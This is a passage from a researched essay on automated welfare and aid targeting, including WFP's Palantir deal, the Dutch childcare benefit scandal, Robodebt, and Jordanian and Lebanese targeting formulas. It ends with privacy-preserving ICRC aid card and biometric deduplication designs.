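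Campaigners objected at once in Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019), warning that merging datasets could let someone identify individuals even after WFP had removed the names. They also complained that WFP had published nothing about how it chose the company, and asked for outside audits.

In August 2026 journalists published a leaked audit of the arrangement. WFP's inspector general had produced it in August 2025, though some coverage called it a UN audit. The auditors rated the failures on privacy and risk management as high priority. They found that WFP had not adequately addressed privacy concerns that staff and outsiders had raised about DOTS, and that it had no "clearly defined exit strategy" if it wanted to leave Palantir. According to the letter, a 2020 legal review had reportedly identified a clause allowing Palantir to use data for "performance improvement", which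 might include improving what it sells to other customers.

The inspector general's public report for 2025 is much blander. It covers what is probably the same audit in one paragraph, which gives an overall rating of "some improvement needed" and lists better governance of DOTS among the tasks. The paragraph also mentions a problem at least as serious: WFP still had to carry out privacy risk assessments for SCOPE, the system in which it had wanted to enrol nine million Yemenis six years earlier. Elsewhere the report notes that a restructuring in 2025 had removed WFP's regional data protection leads.

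WFP has replied that no information about recipients passes through Palantir's software. Jean-Martin Bauer, its director of food security analysis, told a UN committee this on the record, and managers repeated it in a letter to staff. But the campaign group Tech for Bad found a WFP document that lists DOTS, used for "data reconciliation", among the applications around SCOPE. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership*, which summarises the group's work, says that the software handles data on beneficiaries "in aggregate form".

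To reconcile deliveries, WFP might need only the number of rations each site handed out, which is not personal data but can still be dangerous. If a village near a front line drew 300 rations in May and 180 in June, anyone who sees the totals learns that many of the villagers have left and which road still reaches the rest. The open letter concedes that there is no proof of anyone having misused WFP's data this way. Its stronger complaint is that outsiders cannot check. Palantir has had a partnership with Israel's defence ministry since January 2024, and WFP delivers food in Gaza, so people there have reason to want more than an assurance that their data is safe.

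WFP has kept Palantir anyway. Kimery (2026), in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, reported on 10 August that the renewal was still in preparation, but according to the September open letter, WFP renewed in July for another five years. Either way, WFP seems to have committed itself before it had a way out. Publishing the contract and a plain list of the data fields that enter DOTS would answer most of the critics' questions, and would do WFP very little harm if Bauer is right.

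### Less theft, or fewer people fed?

The Houthis and WFP both assumed that fingerprints would change who got the food. The best tests of that assumption come from India, where the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran two very large randomised experiments with state governments.

In Andhra Pradesh the government introduced biometric smartcards for wages and pensions in some areas before others. Economists compared the payments officials recorded with the payments households said they had received. The gap between the two, known as leakage, fell by about 41% in the employment programme, and access did not get worse. The state had not made the cards compulsory everywhere, so people without one could often still collect their money.

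In Jharkhand, requiring a fingerprint to buy subsidised food did not by itself reduce leakage. But people who had not already linked an identity number to their ration card, about a quarter of the total, lost around 10% of their benefits. Leakage dropped only when the government started using the records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and sent the shops less. Some of that cut came out of customers' rations.

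Both experiments took place in peacetime, under governments that could discipline a shopkeeper. WFP had less power in Sanaa, and fingerprint readers could address only some of the theft it described. They can expose an invented name or a man collecting for five families, but they can't stop someone diverting a lorry load from the warehouse or a gunman taking half of a family's ration after they collect it. To detect diverted lorry loads, WFP needs to compare what left the warehouse with what people received, the step that worked in Jharkhand. It has since built this reconciliation into SCOPE for Ethiopia and was extending it to 17 other countries in 2025. Its auditors found that the data did not always flow properly between systems and that WFP had not defined what a standard reconciliation should contain.

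The figures agencies usually quote for biometrics, such as UNHCR's lower count in Uganda or the number of duplicates that software has removed, measure the length of a list, not how much food had gone to the wrong people.

Exclusion is much less well recorded. The biometric reader logs a failed match, but not whether the person had walked for three hours or ever came back. A complaints line or household survey might pick up such cases, but the inspector general found that WFP's country offices documented the risk of exclusion poorly and often had long backlogs of complaints. The Engine Room, which studies technology in aid work, similarly found that organisations using biometrics had not fully accounted for the harms. The low numbers on exclusion therefore do not show that few people go without aid.

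The most useful measurement in either war was WFP's survey in Sanaa, which asked people on the list whether they had received their food before WFP had scanned anybody there. Such a survey counts stolen rations and rejected fingerprints alike, because both leave the household with nothing. If WFP had introduced fingerprint readers in half of the city's districts and repeated the survey in all of them six months later, it would have known whether the readers were worth a dispute with the Houthis, who would have had to contest the evidence.

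## Automated welfare and aid decisions in the Netherlands, Australia, Jordan and Lebanon

A fingerprint reader checks that the person collecting a ration is the person on the list. Governments and aid agencies also use software to judge whether someone who receives money is cheating and who is poor enough to receive any, which are harder questions. The best-documented failures in detecting cheating come from the Netherlands and Australia, rich countries at peace with working courts. Aid agencies use software to decide who is poor enough when they don't have the money to help every refugee, and researchers have measured how often it gets this wrong.

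### Fraud scores in the Dutch tax office

Parents in the Netherlands can get back part of what they pay for childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain a mistake, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones. According to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores.

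Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines how the model adjusted itself from experience. Bias can grow in such a system. Suppose two groups each file 10,000 applications, and 5% of each group's applications contain a mistake. If officials check 2,000 from the first group and 1,000 from the second, they will find 100 mistakes in the first and 50 in the second. Software that counts every unchecked application as correct will then rate the first group twice as risky, and officials will keep checking it more.

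The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. On average, parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022).

A check alone would have taken a parent some time and paperwork, but the rule that officials applied afterwards caused financial ruin. Until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the tax authority's view that a parent who broke one condition lost the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €12,000 and left €300 of her own share unpaid could get a demand for all €12,000. If officials also labelled her a deliberate fraudster, she could not repay in affordable instalments.

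The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly on low incomes, of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December for its use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

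The model was only one cause of the harm. Some of the worst-treated families lost their benefit regardless of their score, because investigators suspected their childcare agency and stopped payments to all its clients. The model made officials more likely to check a foreign parent's claim, and the law let those officials do great damage over a small mistake.

### The SyRI ruling

System Risk Indication (SyRI), a different Dutch system, let the state combine records on work, tax, benefits, debts, housing and much else, and search them for people likely to commit fraud. The state used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups, a trade union and two writers sued, and on 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

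The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim. They objected that the state had disclosed neither the model nor its risk indicators, so nobody could check whether the model was accurate or discriminatory. The state also did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. The state did not appeal.

The ruling is useful beyond the Netherlands because the claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had harmed a particular person, which would have been nearly impossible because the information they needed was secret. People under occupation face the same difficulty in proving harm from an army's security scores. The ruling did not end fraud profiling, however. NL Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 a Dutch commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

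### Robodebt: one year's income in 26 slices

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used much simpler software. It compared the earnings that people on benefits had to report every fortnight with tax office records of what their employers had paid them over the year. If a person did not supply payslips to explain a difference, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

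Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in a warehouse from July to December, then loses the job and claims a benefit from January to June. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings she reports | no benefit, so no report | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |

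Averaging makes it look as if she hid A$500 of earnings in every fortnight on benefit, or A$6,500 in all. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that the state overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight and bills her A$2,600, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount all year, and people who move on and off benefits usually have uneven earnings.

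Before Robodebt, officials usually asked employers for details when the figures did not match. The scheme passed that work to the person with the debt, who might need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. It also raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme and collected A$751 million of it. Justice Bernard Murphy thought it should have been "obvious" that many people on benefits have no steady income, according to The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter': Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). He was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and attributed the failure to "a stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

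A Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. According to SBS, the claimants' lawyers appealed because the 2021 settlement had not taken this evidence into account.

The Australian government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. With costs, the total is A$548.5 million (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, The New Daily, 2026), an average of A$3,800 each. One of them, Katherine Prygodicz, led the case after the government twice pursued her for more than A$14,000 (Garbutt-Young,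 2026).

### Exclusion error

A targeting score usually comes from a proxy means test. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) says at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use this method. An agency interviews a few thousand households in depth and measures what they spend. It then uses a statistical model to estimate how well simpler facts, such as family size, schooling or car ownership, predict that spending, and to give each fact a weight. The agency adds up the weights for every household and pays the ones with the lowest predicted spending.

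The exclusion error is the share of entitled households that this method leaves out. Suppose an agency can pay 40,000 of 100,000 households and wants to reach the 40,000 poorest. If its score misses 12,000 of them, the exclusion error is 12,000 ÷ 40,000, or 30%. The agency pays 12,000 better-off households instead, so the inclusion error, the share of payments that go to the wrong households, is also 30%. A random lottery would miss about 60% of the poorest households, twice as many as the score does.

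A low budget also causes exclusion. If 60,000 households qualify and the agency can pay only 40,000, a third of them get nothing even if the scoring is perfect. *AllotNet* (2026) tests one scoring rule on older humanitarian surveys, including one from Kismayo in Somalia. When the rule could select only 15% of households there, it missed 62% of the people in serious need, although fewer than one in five of its choices were wrong. When it could select as many households as were in need, it still missed 35% because of scoring errors.

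### Jordan's Takaful formula

Jordan's main cash programme, best known by its original name, Takaful, pays Jordanian citizens. The World Bank helped finance it. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, first rejects households that fail basic eligibility tests and then ranks the rest by estimated income. More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023).

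Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people, 36 of them Takaful applicants, and mainly criticised the formula for measuring poverty inaccurately. A family may use a lot of electricity because its flat has no insulation, or keep an old car to fetch water. "The car destroyed us," said Mariam, from a poor village in the south, whose family lost its payments in 2022. The fund replied that about a quarter of recipients own cars and that a car rules a household out automatically only when it is under five years old. A business does so once its value reaches 3,000 dinars.

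The fund refused to give Human Rights Watch the weights, which it said were "constantly changing". Anyone can now check a version of them, because Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, printed the formula. They had worked with the fund on an evaluation of the programme. The cut-off was 119.2 dinars per person per month, a line that the fund set according to its budget. The weights appear to predict the logarithm of spending per person, as such formulas usually do. On that reading they have some surprising effects:

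- One 20-year-old car raises a household's estimated income by nearly 30%. A family that the formula puts at 100 dinars a person without the car would be at about 129 with it, and would get nothing.
- A household headed by a widow comes out about 7% richer than the same household headed by a man. The fund had told Human Rights Watch that households headed by women were more likely to qualify.
- Counting a family of five as one person raises the estimate by about two thirds. The fund does this to Jordanian women with foreign husbands, because it counts only citizens and these women cannot pass on their citizenship to their children. Hiba, who is married to a Syrian and has three children, received emergency payments in the pandemic and has had none since.

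The fund also compares its estimate with the income the applicant reports and uses whichever is higher, so the comparison can only count against the applicant. This can penalise people who overstated their income to get past the application form, which rejected applicants whose expenses were much higher than their income. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had changed their figures for this reason, some by inventing income. The fund says it allows expenses up to about 20% above income, a limit it introduced because many people had claimed no income and high costs. Janz and Nimeh recommend ranking people by the estimate alone.

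The World Bank told Human Rights Watch that Takaful was "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective" anti-poverty programmes in Jordan. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) credits it with cutting poverty by 1.4 percentage points and estimates that it covered 62% of the poor in 2021. That would mean it missed about 38% of the poor, but 2021 was a year of emergency pandemic payments. The International Labour Organization found that all of Jordan's social assistance reached less than a third of the officially poor, according to Human Rights Watch. Neither coverage figure distinguishes people left out by the formula's mistakes from those left out because money was short.

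The strongest reason to suspect that the fund wrongly excludes families without noticing is the way it checks its data. Janz and Nimeh point out that social workers visit households the formula selects, but often not those it rejects. The visits will therefore catch a family that hid a shop, but rarely one rejected because a car it sold is still on the government's register. That family has to appeal. The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 staff working on Takaful. It reported a response rate of 98%, but that doesn't show how many decisions it corrected.

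### Scoring Syrian refugees in Lebanon

UNHCR and WFP have used a score to distribute cash to Syrian refugees in Lebanon since 2016, and its error rates are public. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, which was used to divide more than $380 million a year. Several co-authors worked for UNHCR, but they tested the model properly. They built it from a survey of 4,364 households and UNHCR's registration records, which cover details such as age, schooling, disability and district. The agencies could then score every registered family without visiting it.

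The model was meant to select households that spent less than $87 per person per month. It missed 26.7% of them, and 30.9% of the households it selected spent more than that. Interviewers then visited 521 households that had not been used to build the model, and the error rates were 29% to 30%. Selecting the same number of households at random would have missed about 45%.

Visiting every family to ask about its possessions would have reduced the errors by only about two points. At $25 each, visits to 200,000 households would have cost around $5 million, enough to pay for aid to about 2,300 more families. The visits would have kept roughly the same number from being wrongly excluded. Adding one question about the type of housing would have reduced the errors nearly as much as the visits.

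The calculation supports the agencies' choice of method, but with about 110,000 households below the line, an error of 26.7% means that around 29,000 poor households had the wrong score. A shortage of money was a larger problem. In 2018 the two agencies' main cash programmes reached about 56,000 severely vulnerable families, only half of the total, though many others received food aid.

The agencies also had to define poverty. *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs* (Altındağ, O'Connell and Achour, 2024) describes a 2021 test in which the agencies randomly assigned the whole refugee population to one of four definitions, which set how much money each district received. The farming district of Zahle, where rents are low and food is easy to find, received 15.6% of the budget when the agencies defined poverty by low spending and 4.9% when they defined it by how families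 coped with hunger. The definition changed how much aid about 35% of households received. Neither definition is a mistake in the model, so the choice would not show up in an error rate. Refugees in Zahle who lost cash could have learned why only if the agencies had explained it.

Development Pathways, a social policy consultancy, argues from its own study in Lebanon that agencies concentrate too much on improving their formulas and too little on talking with Syrian and Lebanese communities. Explaining the score to a family wrongly denied aid would not feed them, but it might let them point out that the agency had recorded the wrong number of children.

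### Togo's phone records

Togo offers the best evidence that machine learning can do better. The government wanted to send emergency cash to poor rural people during the Covid-19 pandemic but had no register of who was poor. It chose the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, then used a model that predicted people's spending from their phone use. With GiveDirectly, an American charity, it paid hundreds of thousands of people between November 2020 and August 2021. They registered by text menu and received five monthly payments on their phones, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021).

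*Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with choosing people by area. These are relative reductions, so if selection by area misses half of the poorest people, the phone model would miss between 40% and 48%. The model would correctly rank a poor person against a better-off one about 70% of the time, compared with 64% and 59% for two ways of ranking by area and 50% for a coin toss. The economists who ran the evaluation also found that a full register of households would have done better than the phone records, but Togo did not have one.

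The trial supports using phone data as an emergency measure when nothing better is available. People needed a SIM card to apply, and *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) shows that the model's accuracy differed between regions.

In Afghanistan, before the Taliban takeover, researchers tested how well phone records identified the very poorest households, compared with surveys of spending and surveys of possessions. The phone records did nearly as well. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) also found that the three methods mostly made mistakes on different households, so combining them could reach many people whom one method misses. But phone records show whom people called and when, which can be used for link analysis. If an Afghan aid programme had collected them, the Taliban would have had another database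 to look for.

### What exposed the Dutch and Australian schemes

Both scandals took years to come out, and no single institution exposed either of them.

| | The Netherlands | Australia | People under occupation or displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Backed the all-or-nothing rule until 2019, then struck down SyRI in 2020 | A tribunal member rejected averaging in 2017; the government conceded a test case in 2019 | Few rights of appeal against an occupier, and none in court against a UN agency |
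| Ombudsman | Criticised the treatment of parents in 2017 | Examined Robodebt in 2017, but departments misled the office | Usually none with power over the army or agency |
| Press | RTL Nieuws and Trouw pursued the story from 2018 | Reporters and campaigners collected cases from 2016 | Mostly foreign reporters and leaks |
| Parliament | Two persistent MPs, then an inquiry in 2020 | Senate inquiries, then a Royal Commission after a change of government | No vote over the occupier or agency |

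The Australian tribunal decision shows that a government can lose a case and continue the same practice. The tribunal member ruled that an averaged figure could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which would have led to a public ruling, and it kept sending debts to other people for more than two years. The scheme stopped only when the government faced a court case it feared losing, with lawyers prepared to represent everyone affected.

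The Dutch and Australian victims also had evidence to show a lawyer or reporter, because the false debts came in letters stating the amount claimed. They could compare letters and see that the same thing had happened to thousands of others. A household wrongly scored as too well off for aid receives no payment and perhaps a text message. Takaful's message told applicants that they were "not among the poorest". They compared their experiences on Facebook but could not see the data behind the decisions. Refugees who organise a protest have more to lose, since the agency they criticise may also issue their papers.

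People under occupation have some recourse. Palestinians in the West Bank, for example, can petition Israel's Supreme Court, which has sometimes ruled for them. Donors may be the most promising substitute for a parliament. American lawmakers created the inspector general who investigated the aid programme in Afghanistan, and any donor could require error rates to be published as a condition of funding. But donors answer to their own taxpayers, who care more about fraud than about a Syrian family left out of an aid programme. Australian voters also funded Robodebt, and many of them approved of it for several years.

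### Would a human official do worse?

Defenders of automated aid can reply that these comparisons use the wrong standard. In an occupied town, the alternative to a score may be a soldier who despises the inhabitants or a local official who sells places on the list, rather than an honest Dutch civil servant. In Sanaa, officials falsified records and interfered in the choice of recipients with no algorithm involved, whereas in Lebanon neither refugees nor field staff could alter the scores. Altındağ and colleagues also cite a review of aid programmes in which a quarter did worse than handing out money at random.

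Human judgement can be biased too, even in calmer places. During a video visit for Takaful, an interviewer asked a couple in Amman to point the camera at "something messy" to prove they were in need. The best-known alternative to a formula is to let neighbours rank each other by need, which uses knowledge that surveys lack. Experiments suggest that this is no more accurate than a formula, though people like it better. Under occupation, it would also put pressure on the people doing the ranking. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) proposes asking a small sample of communities to rank their members and using those rankings to set the formula's weights, so most communities would not have to do any ranking.

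The reply is a good defence of ranking the poor by score, at least where the score's errors are known, but a weak defence of automated accusations. Robodebt was worse than the officials it replaced, who had at least asked for payslips, and the Dutch model referred suspects to officials and replaced nobody. A bad weight in a model also applies everywhere the model is used, and few people can see it, whereas a corrupt clerk damages one district, where people usually know about it.

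An occupier might also be tempted to use predictors such as a relative in prison or a refusal to take its passport, much as the Dutch list included citizenship. The Dutch used nationality for years despite having a data protection regulator and a free press. People under occupation would have less chance of finding out, so publishing the formula matters more for them than for the Dutch. Publication would help some people cheat, but a man in Mariam's village already had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name while the formula was secret.

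Field staff should be able to add a family the score has clearly missed, with a written reason, but not to remove one. That would keep most of the protection against spite and limit bribery to the places set aside for additions. Somebody also has to visit families the score rejects. In the example with 100,000 households, 60,000 get nothing, and 12,000 of those are among the poorest. An agency that visited 1,000 rejected households at random would find about 200 that should have been paid, and could estimate the exclusion error at between 26% and 34%. The visits would cost $25,000 at the Lebanese price of $25 each. An army that wanted to hide its error rate would probably refuse to pay for them, but an aid agency could make the visits if the army gave its workers access.

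## Aid systems built to hold less data

Publishing error rates and visiting rejected families would help people denied aid because of a score, but the agency would still hold a register that somebody could steal or demand. The ICRC has tried to hold less data by restricting its use of biometrics. Its data protection office has also helped researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, and CISPA, a German security institute, design two aid systems that need less personal data.

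### The ICRC's biometrics policy

The ICRC's policy (2019) approves seven uses of biometric data. Most are unrelated to distributing aid, including identifying human remains and putting an inked fingerprint on a travel document for someone without papers. To check who is collecting aid, the ICRC may put a biometric template on a card that the recipient keeps, but it may not keep a biometric database of recipients. People can receive services without providing biometrics.

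Before each new project, staff at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) must assess the risk that the organization or a partner could be forced to hand over the data. According to Biometric Update's *Red Cross adopts new biometric data policy*, the ICRC may share biometrics with a government only if five conditions are met, one of which is the person's permission.

The ICRC's *Facilitating innovation, ensuring protection*, a post explaining the policy, gives two advantages of the card. Recipients who change their minds can destroy it, and no government can make the ICRC hand over fingerprints it does not have. The post also rejects consent as a legal basis in many emergencies. For aid cards, the ICRC relies instead on its legitimate interest in efficiency and accountability, which it must weigh against the risk to recipients.

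The ICRC concedes that agencies have long distributed aid without biometrics. This makes it harder to meet a rule in its biometrics policy that staff must establish, before using biometrics, that they could not achieve their purpose any other way. A programme might pass that test if armed men regularly take people's cards, but it should not pass if its only aim is to shorten queues.

The ICRC did not intend its ban on a central database to be permanent. Hayes and Marelli (2023) describe it as ruling out central databases "in the short term", and the ICRC promised to review the policy at least every three years. At the end of May 2026, the ICRC's website still carried the August 2019 text, so the published rule appears unchanged.

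### The 2022 hack

In January 2022 the ICRC announced that hackers had broken into servers holding the names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their families, detainees, and children separated from their parents. The records came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, and the hackers had access to the servers for about two months.

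Like UNHCR, the ICRC has legal immunity, but immunity does not stop hackers. *Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) cites the attack as a reason not to build a valuable database.

The ban on biometric databases for aid would not have prevented this theft. The stolen records came from the ICRC's work reuniting families, which depends on comparing a mother's request in one country with a child's record in another. This requires some central record, so the ICRC can only limit what goes into it and protect it well. A ration programme needs no such comparison, so it can hold much less data.

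### Household cards for rations

In *Not Yet Another Digital ID*, Wang, Lueks and colleagues (2023) describe a ration card that proves a household's entitlement without revealing who its members are. They met the ICRC's data protection office weekly for more than a year and held workshops with field staff. At the time, most ICRC distributions still used paper. Paper records are slow to search, and a paper list exposes everyone on it if somebody takes it.

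They trust the office that registers households, because somebody has to decide who qualifies. Recipients may try to cheat. The people who run distribution points, often outside contractors, may try to track recipients or claim to have handed out more than they did. Auditors may also be too curious. The system works as follows:

1. *Registration.* Village elders or other local people confirm that a household qualifies. Staff load a card with its ration, a random number that they can use later to block it, and the programme's signing key. The card generates a secret of its own.
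2. *Extra cards.* Before distributions start, staff can copy the card for other members of the household, so that a sick mother can send her son.
3. *Collection.* The reader sends the card the current month and a list of blocked numbers. If its own number is not on the list, the card combines its secret with the month to make a tag, and signs it. The reader checks the signature and refuses a tag it has already seen that month. Mother and son have the same secret, so their cards produce the same tag in June and only one of them can collect. The July tag looks unrelated to June's.
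4. *Audit.* The card also produces a commitment, a number that fixes the size of the ration without revealing it.

The commitment is C = g^m × h^r, where m is the ration, r is a random number, and g and h are public values. Multiplying two commitments adds up the rations inside them:

g^m₁ h^r₁ × g^m₂ h^r₂ = g^(m₁+m₂) h^(r₁+r₂)

Suppose three households collect five, five and eight bags of aid. The auditor multiplies their commitments and checks that the result corresponds to 18 bags, without learning which household collected eight. The auditor can then compare this total with the number of bags that left the warehouse.

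A prototype card completed an aid collection in under five seconds with 512 households blocked. Reading the blocked list took 3.3 of those seconds, and this time grows in proportion to the list's length. The ICRC's largest programmes can involve more than 300,000 households a year. If 2% of those households lost a card, the list would have 6,000 entries and each collection would take about 40 seconds. Dividing the programme into areas, each with its own cards and list, would keep the lists short enough to avoid this delay.

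Wang and colleagues also built a smartphone version, which took seconds with 1,024 blocked households. It saves the cost of cards, but a phone's wireless signals can identify its owner to anyone listening.

The registration office still keeps a table linking each household to its blocking number, so a list of recipients exists, though it need not contain fingerprints or any record of who collected aid and when. The reader also receives the size of the ration, so if only one family in a village gets 12 bags, the operator can recognise it every month.

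The card version has a different weakness because every card contains the same signing key. Wang and colleagues assume that nobody can read the data stored inside a card. A thief who did so could make counterfeit cards for any amount of food, and the cards' signatures would pass the audit.

### Checking for duplicates without seeing the fingerprints

The household card prevents people from collecting aid twice, but not from registering twice. Janus, the second design, checks for duplicate registrations. The ICRC's rule of keeping templates only on cards cannot work for this check, because someone registering a second time could leave the first card at home. The ICRC therefore has to store some data itself, and Janus stores it in a form that no single office can read.

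Janus divides the work between the registration office and a second ICRC office, such as headquarters in Geneva. EdalatNejad and colleagues assume that both follow the procedure and do not pool their data, and that an attacker controls only one of them at a time. In the version they recommend for large programmes, a registration goes like this:

1. Headquarters has created a pair of keys and given the registration office only the one that encrypts.
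2. A clerk scans the newcomer's fingers. The office's computer calculates how much they differ from every stored template while the stored templates stay encrypted. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, makes this possible.
3. The office hides each result by subtracting a random number and sends it to headquarters, which decrypts it and sees only a meaningless figure.
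4. The two computers run a joint calculation that removes the random numbers and compares the differences with a threshold. The office learns only whether the newcomer is already registered.
5. If not, the office encrypts and stores the new templates, then deletes the scans.

Headquarters can also replace the keys from time to time. A hacker who copied the encrypted templates in March and stole the key in May could not decrypt them if the ICRC had replaced the key in April.

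In tests by EdalatNejad and colleagues, checking one newcomer against 8,000 people took 4.4 seconds with four fingerprints and 40 seconds with two irises. A version that splits every template into two random halves gives the strongest protection, but took 39 to 52 seconds with only 1,000 people. Another version does the comparison inside a protected part of a processor and took under 50 milliseconds for 8,000 people. Its security depends on the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly broken into such chips. The tests used random data of the right size, so they measured speed and not accuracy.

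Janus can still be misused in two ways. The registration office sees each raw scan before deleting it, so a hacked office could keep copies of new scans. Also, until headquarters stops responding to the office, anyone who controls it can scan a prisoner and learn whether that person is registered. If the programme serves a persecuted group, this may be enough for captors to identify the prisoner as a member.

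### 320 billion pairs

A register of N people contains N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. For 800,000 people, slightly fewer than the Rohingya register in Bangladesh holds, that is about 320 billion pairs. At a false match rate of one in a billion, deduplication would wrongly link about 320 pairs, involving up to 640 people.

Janus is meant for much smaller programmes of around 10,000 people, which have about 50 million pairs. The same error rate would give a 5% chance of at least one wrong link across the programme. Splitting 800,000 people into 80 separate registers of 10,000 would leave four billion pairs and about four wrong links, but a family could register in two areas without being detected. The split would also be needed for speed. If time and data grow in proportion to the register, each check against 800,000 people would take about seven minutes and transfer about 15 gigabytes.

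One fingerprint is not enough to check whether a newcomer is already registered. With a false match rate of one in 10,000, a newcomer to a register of 10,000 people has a 63% chance of a false match. EdalatNejad and colleagues therefore require all four fingers to match. If each finger has a false match rate of 1% and the errors are independent, the combined rate is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, and the newcomer's risk falls to one in 10,000. That estimate is probably too low, because a dirty scanner affects all four fingers at once.

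Requiring four fingerprint matches also makes it easier to register twice. Someone who smudges one finger on purpose will not match their earlier registration, so clerks would have to check the quality of every print. EdalatNejad and colleagues accept more missed duplicates to avoid turning away as many people in need, which is the right priority for food aid.

A wrong match is harder to correct in Janus than in an ordinary register. If software wrongly links two files in a central database, a clerk can usually tell from the photographs that they belong to different people. Janus reveals only that the newcomer resembles someone already registered. The clerk cannot find out whom, so the newcomer has no specific claim to rebut. The ICRC would need another way to decide, such as asking the village committee, and a clear rule that nobody loses food aid because of a match alone.

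### A government, a donor, an army and a lost card

A government that demanded a list of aid recipients would get much less from the ICRC than from UNHCR, which keeps refugees' biometrics in a central database. The registration office holds a table of names and blocking numbers for the household cards, and under Janus it holds templates that it cannot decrypt. But a government can require agencies to hand over names as a condition of working in the country, or register people itself, as Malaysia has done.

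Cash aid creates another gap in data protection because the cards were designed for goods. A bank that pays recipients usually has to know who they are. In guidance for its staff, the ICRC (2026) concedes that complying with its own data rules can be difficult when an outside provider handles the data.

According to the ICRC, donors increasingly want to follow aid from end to end, and suppliers market biometrics as the way to do it. The cards let donors do much of this tracking. A contractor that sold 200 of 1,000 rations would have only 800 valid signatures to show. But an audit of the signatures can't detect a clerk who registers an invented household, or show whether a real household was poor. In Sanaa, where officials falsified records, donors would still have needed WFP's survey of recipients.

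If an army controlled the site, soldiers who seized a reader would find tags and ration sizes but no names, unlike whoever captured the Afghan ministries' computers. They could still film the queue, stop anyone carrying a card, or take the food afterwards. If the cards carried fingerprints, an army that ran the readers could copy the print of every finger placed on them. Wang and colleagues note that the sensor has to be trustworthy.

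An army could also disable the cards. Each card stores the latest month for which it has processed a request and rejects requests for earlier months, which stops operators from checking past collections. If soldiers set a reader to December 2099, every card used with it would reject requests for the real months that followed, and staff would have to replace those cards. Designers could prevent this by making cards accept only dates that the ICRC had signed.

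*A family loses its card.* Staff add its number to the blocked list, which disables all the household's cards, and issue new ones. Until the lost card is blocked, anyone who finds it can collect the ration if it has no fingerprint on it. A new card also creates a new secret and therefore a new tag, so a family that had already collected in June could falsely report its card lost and collect again. Staff can prevent this by starting the new card in July, but an honest family that had not yet collected would then go without June's food. Risking one extra ration seems better than that, and staff could count replacements to see whether many people were abusing the system.

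Staff also have to decide whether the woman reporting the loss belongs to the household. Woodruff and colleagues advise making identity recovery at least as secure as the usual identity check, since thieves target the weaker of the two. Few refugee camps could meet that standard without keeping the fingerprints the design was meant to avoid. A neighbour's word is weaker proof, but a thief who gets past it gains at most a ration.

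### Reviewing a system before it is used

Both papers describe prototypes, and neither reports a field trial. Each leaves practical problems for the agency to solve, such as synchronizing several distribution sites without internet and training clerks. An agency considering either system would need to do its own review.

Woodruff and colleagues, all at Google, wrote their framework for such reviews. They studied 37 real and invented identification systems and drew up 22 factors, each contrasting a lower-risk choice with a higher-risk one. Reviewers go through the factors, consider safer alternatives, and may recommend cancelling the product. Google tried the framework on ten of its own product reviews.

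The household card does well on several factors. Nobody can link one month's collection to the next, the agency can cancel a card, and the data stays with its owner. Janus does worse because it creates a new, though encrypted, collection of biometrics. Both would need a backup for days when the readers fail, such as a printed ration slip.

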